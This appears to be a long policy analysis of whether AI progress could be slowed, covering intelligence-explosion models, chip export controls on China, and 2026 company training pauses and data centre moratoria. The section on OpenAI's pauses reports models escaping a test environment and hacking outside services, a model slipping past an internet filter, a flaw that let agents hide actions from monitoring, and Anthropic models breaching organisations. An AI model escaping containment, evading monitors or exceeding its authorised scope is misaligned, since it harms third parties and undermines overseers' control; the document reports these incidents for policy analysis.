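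Software progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Forethought's r is essentially the ratio λ/β from the earlier model, with research labour as the input instead of experimental compute.

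| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

These figures mostly leave out post-training and new capabilities. Forethought's best guess for AI software, after allowing for both, is between 1 and 4. Hardware was also growing in the periods behind these estimates, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

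Forethought suggests several ways in which AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Research could also move towards prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps), which need few large experiments.

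Training time is another possible limit, since a large run takes months. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

These replies are plausible, but most are guesses about what future systems could do. They are also weaker if new methods save compute mainly in large runs, as the experiments on Transformers suggest, because fixed hardware would rule out ever larger runs. Forethought's researchers still expect a large effect. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

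### Whether researchers can replace compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The higher σ is, the more easily one input replaces the other, and if σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi service needs cars and drivers.

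The standard formula for combining the two inputs is

R = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and a is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and AI systems multiply research labour by 1,000:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330x |
| 1 | 32x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
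| 0 | none |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends on which input is scarcer today. With σ at 0.5 and a weight of only 10% on compute, the ceiling would be ten times current effort instead of twice.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) attempts to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and companies responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally, which gave an estimate of 2.58. Taken literally, this means AI researchers could largely replace missing compute.

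Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. It measures the compute input as the number of such experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The leading models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

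The data cannot show which version is right, largely because companies do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stays constant, although the second version is meant to measure how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, but if it did change, both estimates could be wrong.

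The estimates have other weaknesses. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the salaries are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Prices, salaries and model sizes also changed steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression.

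An experiment would provide much better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Since this would be expensive, the paper suggests using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

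### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published in September 2026, tries to measure the feedback without settling the value of σ. Progress sustains itself on fixed inputs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
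- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities
- the number of points that the index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7

The first number is about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

The economists roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was not clearly above zero, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is 9% growth per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the feedback was probably well below the threshold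 on average over this period.

It is getting stronger, however. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But there is also evidence of diminishing returns. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of nanoGPT, and their gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' gains diminished much more slowly.

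Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI divides the feedback differently in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In his model, AI can improve by doing more kinds of research task or by doing the same tasks with less compute. Neither is enough alone. If AI needs less compute but still can't do certain tasks, the people who do those tasks limit overall progress. If it learns new tasks without needing less compute for each, the same chips have to cover more work, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

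Both kinds of improvement must be fast enough relative to the growth in research effort. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1:

| Kind of improvement | Central estimate of return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the same tasks with less compute | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Doing more kinds of task | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover the published estimates. A more robust result is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. The rate of efficiency growth was also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

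Tadepalli concludes that a government could prevent an explosion by slowing efficiency gains alone. On his central estimate, reducing the return to efficiency by about 6% would be enough. That figure depends heavily on the central estimate, which is barely above the threshold. At the top of the interval, the return would have to fall by 60%.

His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments. It therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop the feedback it describes, which is an important gap for anyone considering a hardware freeze.

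### Freezing hardware before and after automation

A freeze on total hardware would make training, experiments and automated researchers compete for the same chips, which a limit on the size of training runs would not do. The freeze is therefore the stronger measure against automated research, but its effect would still depend on how much research AI could already do.

If the simple model is right, a freeze before automation would quickly slow algorithmic progress. In Forethought's example for the period after full automation, software first doubles in a month because so many AIs are doing research. Even if r is only 0.7 and progress keeps slowing, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year on fixed hardware. Forethought compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from hardware and software together. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third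 12 and the fourth fewer than 8.

The one-month starting point is a guess, and it could be much too fast if compute for experiments is scarce. But the comparison gives a reason to freeze hardware early if the aim is to slow progress. Once AI can do all the research, progress might still continue at today's pace or faster for about a year after a freeze, and governments would need other ways to limit the research.

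## What export controls on chips have done to China's AI progress

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. China has the second most computing power for AI, after the United States, so this is the largest real-world test of slowing AI by restricting hardware. The test is imperfect because the rules keep changing, Chinese companies have found other sources of computing power, and American officials wanted to keep China behind, not to slow AI as a whole.

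### The rules and their reversals

The first controls covered chipmaking machines and individual companies. In 2019 the Dutch government barred ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 it extended the ban to the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. It restricted exports of all advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. American controls now also cover high-bandwidth memory.

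Nvidia responded to the export controls with weaker chips for China, first the H800 and later the H20. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule determined who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could use them. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

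American policy then changed direction several times. The Commerce Department required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Chinese regulators responded by banning purchases of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic ones, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. One condition limited sales to China to half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

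The rules tightened again later in 2026. On 31 May Commerce confirmed that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, though some officials dispute that there was ever a gap in the rules. A further rule, restricting rented computing power, took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Commerce also began requiring licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

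In early December 2026, the H200 is still the most advanced chip China may buy, as the US Treasury secretary confirmed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But almost none are arriving. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

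The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill. The bills, which are not yet law, would restrict chip sales further, stop sales of most of the remaining DUV machines, and require chips to carry location tags. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested China could have Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

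### Chipmaking

The effect of the controls is clearest in Chinese chip factories. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines because it can't buy anything better. To print very fine circuits, these machines must expose the same layer several times, and each extra step adds cost and errors. Industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times say about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as much silicon for each working chip. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese manufacturers can't shrink their transistors any further with the tools they have.

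Chinese factories have plenty of DUV machines, because the controls came in stages, which gave them time to stock up. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Even so, Huawei produces very little computing power by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar figure even with deliberately generous assumptions. If Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, the computing power it produced would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because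 Nvidia's would grow faster.

Memory may now limit Chinese chip production more than lithography does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggled memory would help, but not enough to make Huawei competitive. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

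The main argument against the controls is that they have given China a reason to build its own industry. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate in the Hindustan Times. Beijing's ban on the H20 suggests that it also sees an opportunity to build up domestic suppliers. But Chinese developers have been slow to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unreliable and badly documented software, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for several years. Among models developed only in China by 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts just two trained on Chinese chips. The controls have stimulated China's chip industry, but its growth probably won't make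 up for the lost imports this decade. It is much harder to say whether it will after 2030.

The Hindustan Times opposes the ban on DUV machines partly because sales to China help pay for Western toolmakers' research. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. For someone who wanted to slow hardware progress everywhere, reduced funding for that research would be a reason to support the ban.

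### Computing power

Customs and production records indicate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

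Figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so its totals don't reflect differences in memory or software.

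Smuggling appears to make the controls weaker in practice than on paper. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. This figure combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on allegations of missing or diverted chips, with one of about 700,000, based on reports on the resale market inside China. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade goes undetected.

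Other estimates overlap with this one. For 2024 alone, CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 169,000. Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

These figures allow a rough estimate of smuggling's effect. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the stock is about 22 million. Legal imports and domestic production gave China around 1.2 million, or 5% to 6%. Smuggling raised China's share to about 9%. That increased China's supply by about half, but China still has only a small fraction of what the United States has.

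Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates don't include it. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity could reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The November rule covers rented capacity but allows licences case by case, so its effect will depend on how many the Commerce Department grants.

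China has fewer chips partly because of American policy, but its companies' lower revenue and Beijing's own restrictions also contribute. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and would probably have bought less hardware than those two even in a free market. Beijing's restrictions matter because 600,000 H200s are held in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips nearly match the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025. These other causes make it hard to say how much of the shortage in 2026 is due to American controls. The effect of export controls on chipmaking is much clearer, because China would certainly buy the restricted machines if it could.

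### DeepSeek-V3

People on both sides of the debate over export controls cite DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and that came close to the best American models of the time. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Josephson compares this with 30.84 million hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. DeepSeek had apparently matched a leading American company with one eleventh of the chip time, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the controls.

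The comparison exaggerates what DeepSeek did. An H800 does most AI arithmetic as fast as an H100, and its main handicap is slower connections to other chips. The two models also differ in design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, DeepSeek needed about one eleventh as many operations. That is enough to explain almost all of the difference in chip time. Meta chose a simpler design even though mixture-of-experts models existed long before the export controls, so Llama is a poor guide to the minimum chip time an American company would have needed.

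Chip hours for the final run also leave out the experiments that led to it. If experiments took up as large a share of DeepSeek's compute as Epoch AI estimates they did of OpenAI's in 2024, developing the model took around ten times as much computing power as the final run.

Export controls could hardly have prevented the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from a Chinese company. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could have finished the run in under twelve days, and 10,000 chips are about half of one percent of what China had at the end of 2025. The H800 was also legal to sell to China until October 2023. The model's success could be read as a failure of the controls, but it is better evidence about the first version of the rules, which let Nvidia sell a chip almost as good as the one they banned, than about the stricter versions that followed.

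The opposite reading is that the controls worked, since computing power remained DeepSeek's main constraint. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on chips were the company's problem. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country short of chips can still supply a few important projects, but that the shortage limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. RAND also expects the controls to matter more as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs.

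Josephson's view is closer to the second reading. He argues that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so limits on hardware make such methods harder to find and test. He thinks this slows progress but doesn't halt it, because other improvements continue.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the controls were meant to keep any Chinese company from training a strong model or to limit the whole industry. They failed at the first and have probably had some effect on the second. Those who argue that the controls have limited the industry can explain any Chinese success by saying that it would have been greater without them, which weakens their argument. It would be more convincing if Chinese models fell further behind as the largest training runs grew.

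### How many months behind

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese models will be only three to six months behind American ones, even though the United States has five times the computing power. It attributes the small gap to both countries dividing their computing power among many companies, since a model's strength depends on how much one project can gather. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI between 5% and 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips more than the United States did, it could catch up or even lead.

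A lag of a few months seems small for a country whose chips are three to four years behind. But a large shortage of computing power translates into a short delay when the frontier is moving fast. Suppose the effective compute of the leading models grows by a factor of G each year. A developer with equally good methods but only 1/k of the compute will then be behind by

lag in years = ln k / ln G

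| Compute disadvantage (k) | Lag if effective compute grows 15x a year | Lag if it grows 50x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5x | 7 months | 5 months |
| 7x (American compared with Chinese share since 2022) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 25x (Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's in 2026) | 14 months | 10 months |
| 100x (the same in 2028, with Chinese memory only) | 20 months | 14 months |

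The growth rates of 15x and 50x assume that training compute grows 5x a year and that methods improve by 3x or 10x. The formula is crude because it ignores differences in skill and in how each country divides its chips, but for a fivefold disadvantage it gives about the same lag as AI Futures Project expects, or a slightly longer one. On these numbers, China would be less than two years behind even if it had to rely entirely on Huawei's chips.

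The formula can also be used to tell a delay from a slowdown. If China always has a fifth of America's computing power, its models arrive several months late but improve just as fast. They fall further behind only if that fraction keeps shrinking. If training compute grew 5x a year in the United States and 3x a year in China, the lag would grow by a little over two months every year. AI Futures Project thinks the gap in computing power is on track to stay the same size, in which case the controls would cause a fixed delay. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei points to a widening gap, but only in domestic production.

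Many discussions of the Chinese lag use figures for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two are easy to confuse because leading Chinese developers have published the parameters of many of their best models, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. The open-weight lag measures how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one. It would shrink if an American company published a strong model, even if China had made no progress, and it would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing. A measure of the Chinese lag has to include closed Chinese models and exclude open American ones. Both measures usually rely on release dates, so they miss any model that a company has finished but not released.

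Neither lag measures what China could do alone. Chinese researchers read American papers, and developers can distil American models. This brings them closer to the frontier without extra chips, although the frontier itself still depends on someone else's large training runs. Some developers may also have used banned hardware. Singh reports an unproven claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If it is true, these models are mainly evidence of how well Washington enforced the rules.

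### Why one country is a poor model for the world

The controls are reasonable evidence that a government can keep another country's supply of computing power well below what it would otherwise be, at least for several years. They have probably delayed China's AI models by months, though nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. They have worked this well because a few companies in allied countries control the supply of the best chipmaking machines, chips and memory.

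The export controls are much weaker evidence about a worldwide limit, because they have probably not reduced the world's computing power by much. Nvidia can sell the chips it can't sell in China to other customers. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion, and only about 2% of that came from licensed sales of H200s and similar chips to China. The H200 policy required that exports not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers, which suggests that officials thought the two countries were competing for the same limited supply.

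A worldwide limit might work better than the controls have, because much of what China has gained came from abroad. If every country faced the same limit, there would be fewer foreign chips to smuggle or rent, and no stronger foreign models to copy. Governments would also enforce the limit at home. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, so American officials can act only against the trade outside China. A limit that covered Chinese factories would also remove the protected market that has helped Huawei and the local toolmakers.

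A worldwide limit would probably also be harder to maintain. The United States has repeatedly reversed itself under pressure from Nvidia, even though the controls restricted a rival while American companies kept growing. A general limit would cost those companies far more. Barnett infers that hardware controls leave most algorithmic research untouched, but China's record can't show whether algorithms would keep improving under a worldwide limit, because its researchers could borrow methods from laboratories that had all the chips they could buy.

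## Company pauses, data centre limits and government decisions in 2026

The United States designed its export controls to hold back a rival. In 2026 American companies also interrupted AI work at home by voluntarily pausing training, and state governments did so by limiting new data centres. These measures are the two mildest of the five levels of intervention, and hardly anyone was trying to slow AI as a whole. The companies wanted to secure their own systems, and the states were mostly worried about electricity prices, water and the power grid.

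### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could resume.

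On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune adds that other research and customer products did too. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to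 Astra* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was safe enough to release, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a group of testers, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a halt to pretraining.

The September pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, a model in training that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown OpenAI expected did not happen.

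OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and it barred the models from the internet when training resumed. OpenAI still put a new model online four days after announcing the pause, according to the French site Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

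On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, the two outside evaluators had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

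In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release, the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Withholding a model from the public limits the company's revenue, but doesn't by itself stop the company from using it in its own research.

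### Whether the pauses slowed progress

Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities shows no effect so far. In the 5 November update, the best score was still rising at a steady 14 points a year, as it had since September 2024.

OpenAI's two training pauses, which total 25 days, were probably too short to show up in this index even if they worked. If every company in the world had stopped making progress for 25 days, the best score would be about one point lower than otherwise, and OpenAI stopped only part of its own work. Any delay would also show up late, because the models OpenAI was training in August and September may not come out for months. It would not show up at all if a rival had the best model at the time.

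The new safeguards could matter as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. If this overhead applied to all of a company's computing power, which would exaggerate it, the company would have a sixth less compute for everything else. With effective compute growing 15x a year, it would be about three and a half weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would grow only if the share of compute spent on monitoring grew.

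OpenAI says the stronger security had "great cost" and delayed frontier research. It has not published how much research it lost or how much it later made up.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

Anthropic also paused some of its work. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks.

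These cases are good evidence that a company can stop. OpenAI halted work at short notice and kept its largest planned run on hold for weeks while still serving customers. The technical and commercial obstacles to a brief pause were evidently manageable.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that the industry would stop. Each company paused because its own models had got out of control, decided for itself what to fix, and resumed once it was satisfied. None waited for a competitor to agree, and none had to accept falling behind for long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at the company's August briefing of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to move forward and to prepare for similar developments at other organisations. A company that feels this urgency may be willing to pause for two weeks but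 not for a year.

Anthropic had already changed its policy on longer pauses in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone gives up its position without preventing the dangerous technology from arriving. But if every company adopts the same condition, closely matched companies will all keep going, even if each would prefer that they all stopped.

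In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

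Evaluators could make coordination easier by giving each company better evidence of what the others were doing. But evaluators do not slow training by themselves, and support for Amodei's essay was strongest for the step that required the least sacrifice from the companies.

### Limits on new data centres

State and local limits on data centre construction have legal force, so they do not depend on companies' goodwill. Analysts usually measure a data centre's size by its electricity use, and one gigawatt (GW) is enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so refusing to approve new sites in 2026 would mainly affect the computing power available from 2028 on.

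New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts (0.05 gigawatts) while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), more than 12 gigawatts of large projects in the state were seeking grid connections, though some were not data centres. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but its governor vetoed it. According to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026), a stricter New York bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

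Texas had two pauses, which press reports often confused. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a grid connection. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by suspending the approvals that large data centres and cryptocurrency mines need to start drawing power. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

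On 9 November, Norway's grid operator stopped granting new capacity reservations to data centres nationwide. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* reports that developers had asked for about 34 GW, in a country whose demand peaks at about 25 GW.

| Place | What stopped | How long | What the pause left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New data centres above 50 MW | From 14 July, while the state studies their effects | Smaller data centres |
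| Texas, grid | Approvals to power up data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more | From 3 August, with no public end by 28 November | Smaller sites and sites that make no use of the grid |
| Texas, permits | Environmental permits for data centres | 21 September to 16 November | Projects that already had their permits |
| Norway | New reservations of grid capacity | 9 November to at least August 2027 | 0.8 GW already connected; 4.2 GW with reservations keeps its place but still needs approval |

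Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked her state's regulator to pause data centre permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

The exemptions matter because data centres can generate their own electricity. During the Texas grid pause, a developer with a gas plant and no grid connection did not need ERCOT's approval. It still needed an air permit for the plant, so the permit pause should have stopped it from going ahead. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites a report by FracTracker and Public Citizen which found that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three such plants within days of Abbott's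 order. Abbott's press secretary replied that the state had approved no permits. Both accounts could be true if none of the approvals was final.

Some operators of cryptocurrency data centres in Norway are converting them to AI. The government will not allow new crypto sites or give existing ones more grid capacity, so some of the electricity that crypto gives up will probably go to AI. A general limit on data centres can therefore slow AI less than its size suggests, if AI companies can outbid other users for the remaining capacity.

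### How much capacity the limits delay

Estimates of the affected capacity range from a few per cent of American construction to almost half. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted 158.6 GW of projects in nine states whose governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reports an estimate by the research company BloombergNEF that the Texas pause alone put a fifth of the country's planned capacity at risk of delay.

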